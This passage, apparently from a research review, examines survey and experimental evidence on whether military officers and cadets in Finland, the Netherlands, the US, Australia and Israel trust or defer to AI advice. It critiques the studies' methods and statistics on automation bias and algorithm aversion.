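It is also somewhat unclear how much human control the officers wanted. Turunen and Keinonen summarise the officers' condition as a "human on the loop", which usually means a supervisor who can step in. Many officers asked for more than that and wanted a person to make the final decision. Turunen and Keinonen add that a commander who chooses to use an AI-operated weapon has already made a human decision. By that standard, almost any weapon that somebody switches on would meet the condition. Officers who insisted on human responsibility for lethal force probably wanted a stricter standard.

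### The shift in autumn 2025

Answers on restricting AI to routine tasks changed markedly in autumn 2025, when most respondents thought the armed forces should use AI as widely as possible. They argued that restrictions would only give an adversary the advantage, and that states less rational than Western ones would develop military AI anyway. Across the whole survey, the main arguments for AI and cyber capabilities were that Finland must keep up with technology and that its adversaries, meaning Russia, already use them.

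It is hard to tell how much opinion moved. Each course has different students, so the later group may simply have been keener on AI from the start. Turunen and Keinonen counted answers and did not report a statistical test of the change. If the 134 responses were split evenly between an early group and a late one, and opinion was close to evenly divided, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be

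1.96 × √(0.25/67 + 0.25/67) ≈ 0.17

A change smaller than about 17 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The written reasons changed along with the ratings, which makes a real shift more likely but doesn't show what caused it. Better AI products and the war in Ukraine are both plausible causes.

The officers' main argument for wider use is military need, which someone can accept without trusting AI. An officer who expects Russia to use AI may want Finland to have it too, despite its faults, because a rival's use of AI can be a reason to buy a system even though it is not evidence that the system works. This helps to reconcile the Finnish answers with the American conjoint experiment, in which officers' trust in a technology did not depend on whether China or France had also adopted it.

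Asked in the same survey whether forces should refrain from cyber operations whose consequences they could not predict precisely, some officers said it depended on the situation. They would take risks on incomplete information to defend the state's existence, but would be more careful when attacking. Their comments suggest that officers may accept more uncertainty when the stakes are higher. Waiting for certainty is also dangerous when a country's survival is in question. The same officers might accept a less reliable AI system in a desperate defence than in a distant operation, though they were not asked this about AI.

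Turunen and Keinonen conclude that a small nation "cannot afford moral superiority" if this gives its adversaries a significant advantage. That is their judgment about policy, and the officers' answers are evidence only that many of them would sympathise with it. The officers also had little reason to raise legal doubts, because the Finnish survey assumed that every system was legal and that other NATO members had approved a similar solution. These assumptions probably increased agreement, since international regulation raised the American officers' trust.

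Mononen and Pulkka's *Perceptions of Emerging and Disruptive Technologies, 21st-Century skills, and Their Learning Methods* reports a second questionnaire given on the same course. It asked 48 officers about the technologies that NATO considers emerging and disruptive. The officers rated AI the most useful, ahead of big data and advanced analytics, but these ratings don't show how far an officer would rely on a particular system, or for what.

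### The Dutch experiment

An older Dutch study is better designed to isolate the effect of human control. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons*, Verdiesen (2017) gave military and civilian staff of the Dutch defence ministry a story about a drone protecting a supply convoy near Mosul. The drone detects a car approaching at high speed, identifies the driver as a known insurgent and attacks, killing the four people in the car and five children playing nearby.

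Each respondent read one of three randomly assigned versions, all with the same events and deaths. In one, people operated the drone remotely. In the other two it was autonomous, and one of these added that the drone weighed the pros and cons of several options before deciding to attack. Respondents then rated statements from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 100 ("strongly agree"), including one that the drone could be trusted to take the correct actions in future.

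Respondents trusted the human-operated drone more than the autonomous one, had more confidence in it, supported its use more and felt less anxious about it. They also thought it showed more respect for human dignity. Yet they considered the attack equally fair whether or not a person had controlled the drone. The outcome was the same in both cases, so the difference in trust cannot come from a belief that the autonomous drone had done more harm in this attack. It might reflect algorithm aversion, but respondents had only one attack to judge by and could reasonably have expected a human operator to do better in a later, less familiar situation.

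Lushenko cites Verdiesen's thesis for the claim that service members defer uncritically to machines, but Verdiesen's findings do not support it. Like the American officers, the Dutch respondents trusted the machine less when it acted alone, so the two studies largely agree. Lushenko also associates the claim with qualitative work that cannot be proved wrong. Verdiesen did interview six experts, but the main study was a randomised experiment with a preregistered hypothesis that personnel would regard an autonomous weapon as a mere tool with no mental states. The data contradicted this hypothesis, as personnel were more inclined to say that the autonomous drone thought for itself and set its own goals than that the human-operated one did.

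Like the war college experiment, though, the thesis measured stated trust and not reliance, so it cannot rule out automation bias either.

The sample is the study's main weakness. Verdiesen emailed the survey to about 40 military colleagues, who passed it on, and the army advertised it on an internal website. Of 327 responses, 239 were complete and usable. People recruited this way may share their friends' opinions, and the results mix soldiers with civilian employees. The version with the plain autonomous drone also had 32 more respondents than the human-operated version. Verdiesen suggests that people who expected a survey on autonomous weapons may have quit when they saw a human-operated drone. In that case, the two groups would differ in more than the story they read. A software fault could also explain the imbalance and would be less of a concern.

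*Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a later article from the same research, adds a civilian sample. Civilians were also more anxious about autonomous weapons than about human-operated drones, so the Dutch unease may have little to do with military experience.

### British, Australian and Korean studies

Lushenko says that senior officers at Britain's Joint Services Command and Staff College judge AI much as Americans do, but the evidence comes from a study of human augmentation, which means using science or technology to raise a person's physical or mental performance beyond its normal limits. For that study, *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere*, Miron, Sattler and colleagues (2025) held nine focus groups and surveyed 43 serving military personnel about nine ethical principles, and their abstract does not mention AI.

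Some of the principles, such as transparency and accountability, would also suit a decision-support system. Others, such as informed consent, fit poorly. Consent matters a great deal when an army wants to alter a soldier's body, but an officer does not normally consent to planning software in that sense. Miron and colleagues also asked about the development, adoption and implementation of augmentation, which are stages in the life of a technology rather than levels of war. The study is useful for military ethics, but it is weak evidence that British and American officers trust AI for the same reasons. With 43 respondents, a percentage has a margin of error of about 15 points.

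British research on AI in command relies on interviews. For the Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025), researchers spoke to defence practitioners, legal experts and people leading the adoption of AI, and identified problems such as technological limits and legal accountability. Interviews like these can uncover concerns that a questionnaire would miss, but they cannot show how common those concerns are among British officers.

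In Australia, Galliott and Wyatt of the University of New South Wales surveyed cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2019 and published an account in 2022. According to Turunen and Keinonen, people in Australia, Finland and the United States all want to stay involved in decisions and trust AI more when they understand how it works. However, the Australian survey asked about autonomous weapons, and the cadets answered before chatbots had made AI an everyday tool. Most of those cadets are probably serving officers by now, with rather different experience of the technology. Attitudes also do not show how people will act. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, examines conduct through a shooting experiment.

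The Korean study is even less relevant to current questions. Lee and Zo (2017) studied how the Korean military assimilated group decision support systems, software that helps several people share information and reach a decision together. An organisation can fully adopt such software without anyone in it having to trust a machine's recommendation, so the study provides little evidence about whether a Korean officer today would accept a target that an AI system had proposed.

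### China and Russia

Much of what Western readers learn about Chinese and Russian views comes from sources other than officers' answers. The civilian survey that Kahn and colleagues compared with their West Point results included Chinese and Russian respondents, but these were urban adults. Their opinions cannot show what a Chinese colonel thinks, because the colonel was selected and educated differently and would have to live with an AI system's mistakes.

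Scholars also study what strategists write. Puranen, of the Finnish National Defence University, examines the core assumptions about AI in Chinese and Russian debates and asks whether the two states are coming to share an idea of "intelligent warfare". Such research can show which ideas circulate among people who publish on strategy, but officers may privately distrust AI even when their country's doctrine promotes it. Among American officers, similarly, support for some uses of AI exceeded trust in it.

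The Finnish officers' remarks about adversaries need the same caution. Their claim that less rational states will use AI without restraint is a reason they give for their own preferences, not evidence that Russian officers trust AI more than Finnish officers do.

### Why the national results are hard to compare

The main studies asked different people about different things:

| Study | Respondents | What they judged | What they rated |
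|---|---|---|---|
| Lushenko | About 100 students at US war colleges, 2023 | Military AI systems described by nine features | Trust, 1–5 |
| Turunen and Keinonen | 134 Finnish staff-course students, 2023–2025 | AI that manages operations or produces an operational picture | Agreement with statements, 1–5 |
| Verdiesen | 239 Dutch military and civilian defence staff, 2017 | An armed drone that kills insurgents and children | Agreement with statements, 0–100 |
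| Miron and colleagues | 43 serving military personnel, published 2025 | Human augmentation | Importance and appropriateness of ethical principles |

The kind of system matters most. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) argues that academic and policy debates should focus on particular types of system and their uses, because the term "AI" covers too much even within one field such as the military. American war college officers trusted intelligence systems more than strike systems, so if a researcher asked Finns about an operational picture and Americans about a strike drone, their answers could differ even if the two groups held the same views.

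Turunen and Keinonen print their statements in English but do not say what language the officers read. If it was Finnish, the statement about relying on an operational picture may have used the verb *luottaa*, which can mean either "trust" or "rely on". An American researcher who treats trust and reliance as separate concepts could not then tell which one a Finnish officer meant.

Officers in different countries may also use rating scales differently. Suppose that Dutch respondents mark everything *s* points lower than Americans with the same opinions. Their average ratings would then be misleading, but the effect of human control would survive:

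(rating with human control − *s*) − (rating with autonomy − *s*) = rating with human control − rating with autonomy

If one group instead avoids the ends of the scale, the measured effect shrinks but keeps its sign. The direction of an effect is therefore safer to compare than its size, and both are safer than average levels of trust. For this reason, the agreement between the Dutch and American experiments has some value as evidence despite their differences. The Finnish survey did not vary the system at random, so it has no such effect to compare, and its ratings depend directly on the wording and on how Finns use the scale.

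Lushenko calls for cross-national tests, partly because allied forces need to work together. The simplest test would be to show the same randomly varied profiles to officers of similar rank at several countries' staff colleges. Translators would first have to agree on a word for trust, and a second team could check their choice by translating the questions back into the original language.

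## Do officer cadets follow wrong AI advice more often than civilians?

In one study, cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as civilians doing the same task. Kahn and colleagues tested cadets at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with young civilians from an earlier and much larger experiment. The difference is probably real, but its cause is unclear because the cadets were also much better at the task. The researchers also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice equally often. That finding is much less certain, and the data behind it probably include many people who already agreed with the advice.

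### The experiment on 9,000 civilians

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries in 2022: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented each country's adult population, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers.

Respondents did the same aircraft identification task that the West Point cadets later did, and could switch their answer after receiving advice. They first practised on five clear pictures, with no time limit, and found out after each one whether they were right. They then did ten timed rounds, five easier and five harder.

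Horowitz and Kahn expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They predicted that people who know nothing about AI would distrust it, people who know a little would rely on it too much, and people who know a lot would rely on it about as much as they should. To test this, they scored each respondent's "AI background" from 0 to 1, based on familiarity with AI, experience using it and answers to two quiz questions. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 respondents answered both questions correctly.

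The results roughly followed the predicted pattern. After AI advice, people with the least background had an estimated 20% chance of switching. That chance rose to 25% with more background, then fell to 16% for people with the most.

This is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it looks, because a switch counted the same whether the advice was right or wrong. People in the middle of the scale may have accepted more good advice as well as more bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should, excluded studies that measured only switching or agreement for this reason. The percentages also fit the theory's labels poorly. People with the least background, labeled averse, switched more often (20%) than people with the most, labeled well calibrated (16%).

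The 16% is doubtful. The published coefficients give that figure only for a background score of 1, and nobody scored above about 0.9. At 0.9 the same equation gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. The equation also puts the peak at a score of about 0.42, although three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31. In the raw averages, the peak is at around 0.2. So it is hard to say what level of knowledge carries the most risk.

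A less prominent result from Horowitz and Kahn supports the theory better. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of answer switches that corrected a mistake rather than created one rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This suggests that people who knew more about AI were better at choosing when to listen to it, at least if they were poor at identifying aircraft.

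A later study of ChatGPT users gives some reason for caution about this. It found that AI-literate users overestimated their own performance more than novices did, according to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*. The study measured overconfidence, not whether people followed wrong advice, so both findings could be true.

Switching also varied with skill at the task. Respondents who got every practice picture wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every picture right. This difference matters for the comparison with the cadets.

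### How the cadets compared

Kahn and colleagues recruited cadets from an introductory international relations course that everyone at West Point has to take, so the people invited were a fair cross-section of cadets. The course director emailed 529 cadets and offered bonus points worth 0.1% of the course. Of these, 236 (45%) completed the survey, and they may not have been representative of cadets as a whole.

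For comparison, the researchers took the 702 people in the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The two groups were close in age but differed in several other ways:

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 236 | 702 |
| Year tested | 2025 | 2022 |
| Men | 72% | 43% |
| Education in science or engineering | 59% | 36% |
| AI background (0–1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
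| Trust in AI (0–1) | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

Cadets and civilians had almost equal trust scores, but their views of AI differed. Cadets were more likely both to find AI exciting and to worry about its dangers, and they had a much lower opinion of its accuracy. Among civilians, those who thought AI more accurate than people outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were the larger group by 6.9 points.

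The main result comes from the easier rounds, where respondents could check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%).

Kahn and colleagues then looked only at trials where the AI was wrong, and adjusted for AI background, trust, practice accuracy, age and sex. The estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, about twice the first pair of rates because the AI was wrong in only about half the trials. These figures are more useful to a commander because they estimate how often bad advice would mislead someone.

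The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians, do not overlap. They account for each person contributing several trials. Still, the cadets' rate is based on only 20 mistakes.

This result is evidence against the idea that military life makes people defer to machines. Kahn and colleagues had considered that possibility, reasoning that officers under pressure to decide quickly might hand too much over to software. Horowitz and Kahn had justified testing the public in the first experiment by saying there was no reason to expect military personnel to do the task differently, but the cadets did it very differently.

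### Why the aversion figure is doubtful

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. They call such rejections algorithm aversion, and infer that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to accept good advice.

According to the paper, the analysis includes only trials in which the AI contradicted the respondent's first answer. The number of trials suggests that it includes all of them. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine equally likely conditions involved AI advice. The expected number of trials with AI advice is therefore

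cadets: 236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

civilians: 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560

The reported totals are 516 and 1,592. They should have been about half as large if the researchers had kept only the cases where the advice contradicted the respondent's first answer. The computer chose at random whether the advice was right, so about half of it should contradict the first answer, whatever the respondent's skill. An expert would disagree with nearly all of the wrong advice, and someone who almost always answered wrong would disagree with nearly all of the right advice.

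The adjusted rates also suggest that the researchers kept trials in which the advice agreed with the respondent's first answer. The cadets' 20 mistakes are 7.8% of 258, which is half of 516, and the civilians' 143 mistakes are 18.0% of 796, which is half of 1,592. These percentages are close to the 8.3% and 18.2% that the researchers estimated for trials with wrong advice. An example screen in the appendix shows an adviser calling an aircraft friendly after the respondent has already done so, which confirms that some advice agreed with the first answer. The screen doesn't show whether the researchers later removed such trials. Their inclusion is inferred from the counts and could be checked against the raw data.

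If the inference is right, the study counted cadets as rejecting the AI's advice when they identified an aircraft, saw the AI give the same answer and kept theirs. It would have classified them as averse to algorithms if the shared answer was correct, and as rejecting bad advice if it was wrong.

Researchers in this field normally avoid the problem. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) point out that reliance can't be inferred when a person's first answer matches the advice, because the person may have stuck to their own judgment. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) likewise examines over-reliance and under-reliance only where the user's first decision differs from the AI's.

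A rough correction is possible. Suppose the AI was right in 258 of the cadets' trials. They kept their first answer in 229 of these, or 89%. Some of those first answers were already right, and the cadets had no reason to change them. If *s* is the share of correct-advice trials in which people kept their answer, and *a* is the share in which their first answer was already right, then

true rejection rate = (*s* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

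This assumes that nobody abandoned an answer that the AI had just confirmed. For civilians, *s* is 718 out of 796, or 90%. The true rate depends heavily on how accurate the first answers were, which the paper does not report for these rounds:

| First answers already right | Cadets' true rejection rate | Civilians' true rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78% | 80% |
| 60% | 72% | 76% |
| 70% | 63% | 67% |
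| 77% | 51% | 57% |

If both groups were as accurate as they had been during practice, cadets rejected about half of the correct advice that contradicted them, and civilians about four-fifths. The time limit may have made cadets less accurate than that, in which case they rejected a larger share. But as long as their first answers were better than the civilians', they were also more willing to accept a correction. Kahn and colleagues had predicted that cadets would show less aversion than civilians, and took the nearly equal percentages as evidence against this. But rejections should be counted as a share of the correct advice that contradicted each group, and counted that way, the same data might support the prediction.

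Cadets switched about as often for the human analyst (6.1% of trials) as for the AI (6.5%), so they showed no preference for a human adviser of equal quality. Even a corrected figure would therefore not show an aversion to algorithms in particular. Comparing the rejection rates for human and AI advice would test for that aversion more directly.

### Better judgment or better eyesight

Civilians got 52% of the practice pictures right, where guessing would give 50%, while cadets got 77%. It is sensible for someone who is guessing to switch answers if they think the adviser is right more than half the time. A cadet who has recognised the aircraft has a good reason to ignore wrong advice, even without any special understanding of AI.

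The researchers adjusted for practice accuracy, and the difference between the groups survived. But five pictures are a poor test of skill. If every civilian had been equally good at the task, luck alone would have produced a variance in their scores of

0.52 × 0.48 / 5 ≈ 0.050

The actual variance among civilians was 0.25², or about 0.063, so luck could account for about 80% of it. Adjusting for such a noisy score removes only part of the effect of real skill, and some of the rest will look like an effect of being at West Point.

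The civilians may have been more accurate in the timed rounds than in practice. They switched 143 times after wrong advice but only about 78 times after correct advice (796 − 718), whereas guessers would have switched about equally often after each. The imbalance makes sense if roughly 65% of their first answers were right, because wrong advice can mislead only someone who starts with the right answer. They could have learned from the feedback on wrong answers in the practice rounds.

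On that assumption, civilians gave up a right answer in about 28% of the trials in which the AI wrongly contradicted it. Cadets did so in about 10%, if they were as accurate as in practice. They also accepted about half of the AI's valid corrections, so they seem to have told good advice from bad fairly well. This could reflect good judgment about AI, but the results would look the same if cadets were sure of the aircraft they recognised and unsure of the others.

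A follow-up could separate the two explanations by asking people how sure they are before they see any advice. If cadets and civilians who were equally sure still responded differently to a wrong recommendation, skill at recognising aircraft would no longer be a good explanation. The follow-up could also give cadets harder pictures until their first answers were no more accurate than the civilians'.

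### Tested and untested advisers

Cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when researchers told them the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing, a statistically significant difference. The young civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%.

| Adviser | Cadets who switched | Civilians who switched |
|---|---|---|
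| Extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

The overall switching rates are uncertain. The paper's summary statistics put them at 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, about twice the rates in the text, and Kahn and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Cadets switched less often than civilians in both sets of figures.

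The cadets' pattern fits conditional trust well, because they cared whether someone had tested the adviser and hardly cared whether it was a machine. Similarly, the war college officers gave more precise systems higher ratings, but they were only rating descriptions, while the cadets changed their answers.

Kahn and colleagues go too far in taking this as evidence that cadets' trust is properly calibrated. In the experiment, the tested adviser was no more accurate than the untested one, and both were wrong half the time. The cadets had no way of knowing this, and it was reasonable to believe the description, but they were responding to a claim about reliability. A cadet who trusts tested systems more will do well if the testing was sound, but badly if a contractor has exaggerated it or the enemy has since changed its aircraft. To show calibration, researchers would have to make the tested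 adviser more accurate in some trials and less accurate in others, and see whether cadets noticed.

Horowitz and Kahn's full nine-country sample behaved differently from its younger, university-educated members. People in the full sample switched most often for a well-tested human analyst, but they preferred the AI when the adviser was still in testing. Perhaps they thought that an inexperienced person makes more mistakes than unfinished software. The description of testing mattered mainly to people who already trusted AI more than average, so publishing test results may do little to persuade the most sceptical officers.

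### Whether training explains the difference

West Point teaches all its cadets something about AI, and made "The Human and the Machine" its theme for the 2024–25 academic year. Kahn and colleagues suggest that this training helped the cadets, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reported the suggestion as a finding. It also described the cadets' rare errors as trusting "a mistaken chatbot", although the experiment involved no chatbot.

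No one received training as part of the experiment. West Point selects its students, and those it admits may have been more careful or more confident than other students before they arrived. The cadets also took the survey at their course director's request, and may have tried harder than people on a commercial survey panel. Greater effort alone could explain some of the difference in practice accuracy.

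AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers controlled for group, which counts against the idea that knowledge of AI explains the difference between the groups. But they tested only for a steady rise or fall, so they could have missed the pattern Horowitz and Kahn propose, in which reliance rises and then falls as AI background increases.

The three years between the surveys are another problem, because OpenAI released ChatGPT after the civilians had answered. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology, so the task was equally hard in both years. That is true of the first answer, but the decision to switch depends on what people expect from an AI. By 2025 many cadets had probably seen a chatbot give confident but false answers, which could be why they were less inclined than the civilians to think AI more accurate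 than people. The researchers themselves attribute some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI to its spread since 2022.

Nationality may also affect the comparison. The cadets attended one American academy, whereas the civilians came from nine countries, and the adjusted comparison did not control for country. Comparing the cadets with only the American civilians would fix this, but only about 78 of the 702 civilians would be American if each country supplied an equal share.

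It is also unclear how far the cadets' low error rate would carry over to their later work. Horowitz told Defense One that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The experiment did not test errors of omission. Its AI was also wrong half the time, which may have kept people on their guard. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. An officer who has seen a targeting tool get hundreds of identifications right may check the next one less carefully than a cadet checks advice from an unfamiliar AI in a 12-minute survey.

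The stakes were also low, since nobody fired at the aircraft. In experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, aversion to AI advice was especially strong when a strike would cause high collateral damage (abstract in Schneier, 2026, *AI for Military Support*).

The most useful next step, and a fairly cheap one, would be to give the same task to West Point cadets in their first weeks, before the academy has taught them much, and to American students of the same age at other universities. If new cadets already resisted wrong advice as well as the cadets in this study, selection or effort would be a better explanation than training. Testing both groups again in their final year would show how much the cadets had changed and whether the other students had changed just as much.

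## How do soldiers respond to AI advice about using lethal force?

The West Point cadets only had to identify an aircraft. Other researchers have asked soldiers to decide on a screen whether to approve a strike or shoot, and have found little sign that they defer to AI. Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from an AI system than when it came from a human officer. Australian officer trainees made about as many correct decisions to shoot or hold fire whether the AI labels on their screens were right, wrong or missing. Neither study shows that soldiers use AI well, because the Israeli result doesn't show which strikes should have gone ahead, and the Australian labels were wrong so often that ignoring them was sensible.

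### The Israeli strike experiments

Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky (2026) ran the largest study of this kind, *Black Box Warfare*. They built a replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The participants may include enlisted soldiers, so the results are not specifically about officers.

In the University of Haifa project *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants assessed intelligence about a target in a simulated scenario and decided whether to approve a strike. The intelligence came from either an AI system or a human analyst. The project page presents the outcome as an open question. Participants might defer to AI because they see it as objective and efficient, or they might prefer people because AI has limitations and nobody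 can hold it to account.

Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily if a human intelligence officer, and not an AI system, had supplied the information, especially if many civilians could be harmed. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. According to a reader's summary of the study in a comment on Schneier's blog, the scenarios in the second experiment included three points of source data.

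The same reader lists characteristics associated with higher approval: feeling vengeful towards the adversary, being male and having conservative politics. An approval rate therefore partly measures how willing someone is to attack at all, so a high rate for AI-recommended strikes would not by itself show trust in AI. These differences between participants don't undermine the comparison between AI and human sources if participants were randomly assigned a source, because vengeful participants would then be about equally common in both groups.

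### Error, caution or moral preference

Shereshevsky reports how willing participants were to approve strikes, not how often their decisions were correct. The result therefore does not establish whether participants who rejected more of the strikes recommended by the AI were making a mistake, taking a sensible precaution or acting on a moral view. To identify mistakes, researchers would have to decide in advance which recommendations were right and tell participants how accurate each source was.

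Caution alone could produce the whole pattern. Suppose an officer weighs the military value of hitting a genuine target (*V*) against the expected harm to civilians (*H*), which occurs whether or not the target is genuine. If *p* is the probability that the target is genuine, the officer should approve the strike when

*p* × *V* > *H*, or equivalently *p* > *H* / *V*

The more civilians a strike would harm, the surer the officer has to be. Now suppose the officer thinks human analysts are right 90% of the time and the AI 80% of the time:

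| Expected civilian harm | Confidence needed (*H* / *V*) | Human analyst (90%) | AI system (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | Approve | Approve |
| High | 85% | Approve | Reject |

The officer has the same modest doubt about the AI in both rows, but it affects the decision only when many civilians are at risk. That doubt is a misjudgment, called algorithm aversion, only if the AI is in fact as accurate as the analyst. An officer with a moral preference might accept that the two are equally accurate and still demand more certainty from a machine before risking lives, perhaps because an analyst can be held responsible for a mistake.

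The effect of the added information is consistent with both caution and misplaced distrust, because source data lets participants judge the target partly for themselves, with less need to guess how reliable the source is. Three pieces of evidence would not change the minds of people who object to any machine involvement in killing, so such people were probably a small minority in the sample. However, participants always made the final decision themselves, so someone who would never let a machine choose to kill could still approve a well-documented recommendation from one.

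Algorithm aversion can have the effect of restraint in targeting when it leads officers to reject AI advice to strike. As Shereshevsky explains, international humanitarian law permits armed forces to attack lawful targets but does not oblige them to. An officer who turns down a lawful strike therefore breaks no rule, although the enemy may survive to kill someone later.

Officers' restraint in approving AI-recommended targets may do little to limit strikes if AI greatly increases the number of targets. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers approved 90% of the human process's targets and only 60% of the AI's, the number of strikes would rise from 90 to 10,950 a year.

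### Whether the experiments rule out automation bias

Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. The finding counts against a common assumption among legal and ethical scholars that people will simply approve whatever an AI recommends. But a preference for human analysts does not rule out over-reliance on AI. For example, if the AI's accuracy justified approving only half of the strikes it recommended, participants who approved 70% of them would be relying on it too much, even if they approved 80% of the human analyst's.

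It is also unclear how firmly the data support the claim that added information removes the gap. If the 2,015 participants were divided evenly between two experiments and two sources, each group had about 504 people. If each person made one decision and about half of them approved, the margin of error on the gap in either experiment would be

1.96 × √(0.25/504 + 0.25/504) ≈ 0.06

A remaining gap of up to about six percentage points could therefore have gone unnoticed. The gap would have to shrink by about nine points between the experiments for researchers to detect the change. Collecting several decisions from each participant would make the estimates more precise. Even then, the participants in the two experiments may have differed in ways other than the information they saw, unless the researchers randomly assigned people to the experiments.

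A smaller gap may not be an improvement either, because it could mean that participants approved more of the AI's strikes or fewer of the analyst's, and these have very different consequences for civilians. According to the abstract, which Schneier reproduces, the added features led to "more thoughtful evaluations", but a thoughtful officer can still be misled. Three convincing details may make a wrong recommendation easier to accept. Another reader on the blog points out that an analyst who can see some of the system's inputs can't tell what it has left out.

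A third reader notes that participants may also have been more careful because they knew researchers were studying them. The reader contrasts the findings with reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved some AI-generated targets in as little as 20 seconds.

### The Australian shooting experiment

Dobos and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers, none in their first year, at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. The trainees watched the possible target on video, so they had evidence of their own. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues give a fuller account of the experiment in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*.

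Each trainee played a gunner operating a remote-controlled weapon from a shelter 500 metres away to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Civilians in the area also carried weapons, so carrying one did not prove that someone was hostile. The trainees could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. They watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a person appeared and eventually produced an object, and either clicked a mouse to shoot or let the clip run to the end. In one set of clips the object was a rifle or a camera, and in the other it was a gun or a phone. The correct decision was to shoot the people with weapons and no one else.

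About a third of the clips carried correct text labels, another third carried incorrect ones, and the rest had none. The labels were like those of Athena AI, a commercial system that detects and classifies objects on a screen. After 54 trainees had shown no response to the labels, the researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred it and tested another 27 trainees.

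| Share of correct decisions | Correct label | No label | Incorrect label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear footage (54 trainees) | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred footage (27 trainees) | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

These results almost certainly cover both sets of clips, although Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues present them as results for the rifle-and-camera clips. They average out to the overall accuracy of 77.6% in clear footage and 69.4% in blurred footage. The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round. With blurred footage, the trainees did best when the labels were wrong, probably by chance.

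### Why the null result does not prove that labels have no effect

A result can fail to reach statistical significance because there is no effect or because the study is too small to detect one. The table provides a way to estimate how large an effect the Australian study could have missed. Suppose trainees simply copy the label in a share *f* of their decisions and otherwise ignore it, with an accuracy of *a*. Copying a correct label always gives the right answer and copying an incorrect label never does, so

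accuracy with correct labels = *f* + (1 − *f*) × *a*

accuracy with incorrect labels = (1 − *f*) × *a*

The difference between the two, *f*, was 2.7 percentage points in clear footage. With about 216 decisions for each kind of label, the margin of error is about 8 points, assuming every decision is independent, so trainees could have copied the label in as many as 11% of decisions. In blurred footage, the difference was −2.8 points with a margin of error of 12, so they could have copied it in up to about 9%.

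The experiment therefore rules out the possibility that trainees deferred to the labels in a quarter of their decisions, which is useful evidence against the fear that soldiers will stop making these decisions themselves. It does not rule out deference in one decision in ten, which could mean many deaths in a long war. An 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference would have required about 1,100 decisions with each kind of label, or roughly 270 trainees.

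The design also gave trainees good reason to ignore the labels. Correct and incorrect labels were equally common, so a label was no more informative than a coin toss. The briefing warned trainees that labels could be wrong, and many reported losing trust in the AI after its first mistake. Trainees might respond very differently to a system that was right 95% of the time. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest 80% reliability for future experiments.

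Unlike the West Point experiment, the study had no human adviser for comparison, so it can't show whether the trainees distrusted AI in particular.

### Confident mistakes

Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees ignored the labels because they trusted their own eyes. They probably did, but they often misidentified what they saw. Most of the errors came from the clips with a rifle or a camera, because the camera had an unusual shape. Using a model, the researchers estimate that when the person wore military clothing and the label was wrong, trainees correctly shot someone with a rifle 94% of the time in clear footage, but correctly spared someone with a camera only 32% of the time in clear footage and 20% in blurred footage.

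Correct labels apparently did little for the people with cameras. The published coefficients imply that a correct label would have raised the 32% to only 35% in clear footage, and would have lowered the 20% to 16% in blurred footage, though neither change is statistically significant. (The researchers' own table of probabilities seems to contain an error here. It shows correct labels improving decisions about the rifle in blurred footage from 87% to 90%, whereas the coefficients imply a fall to 84%.)

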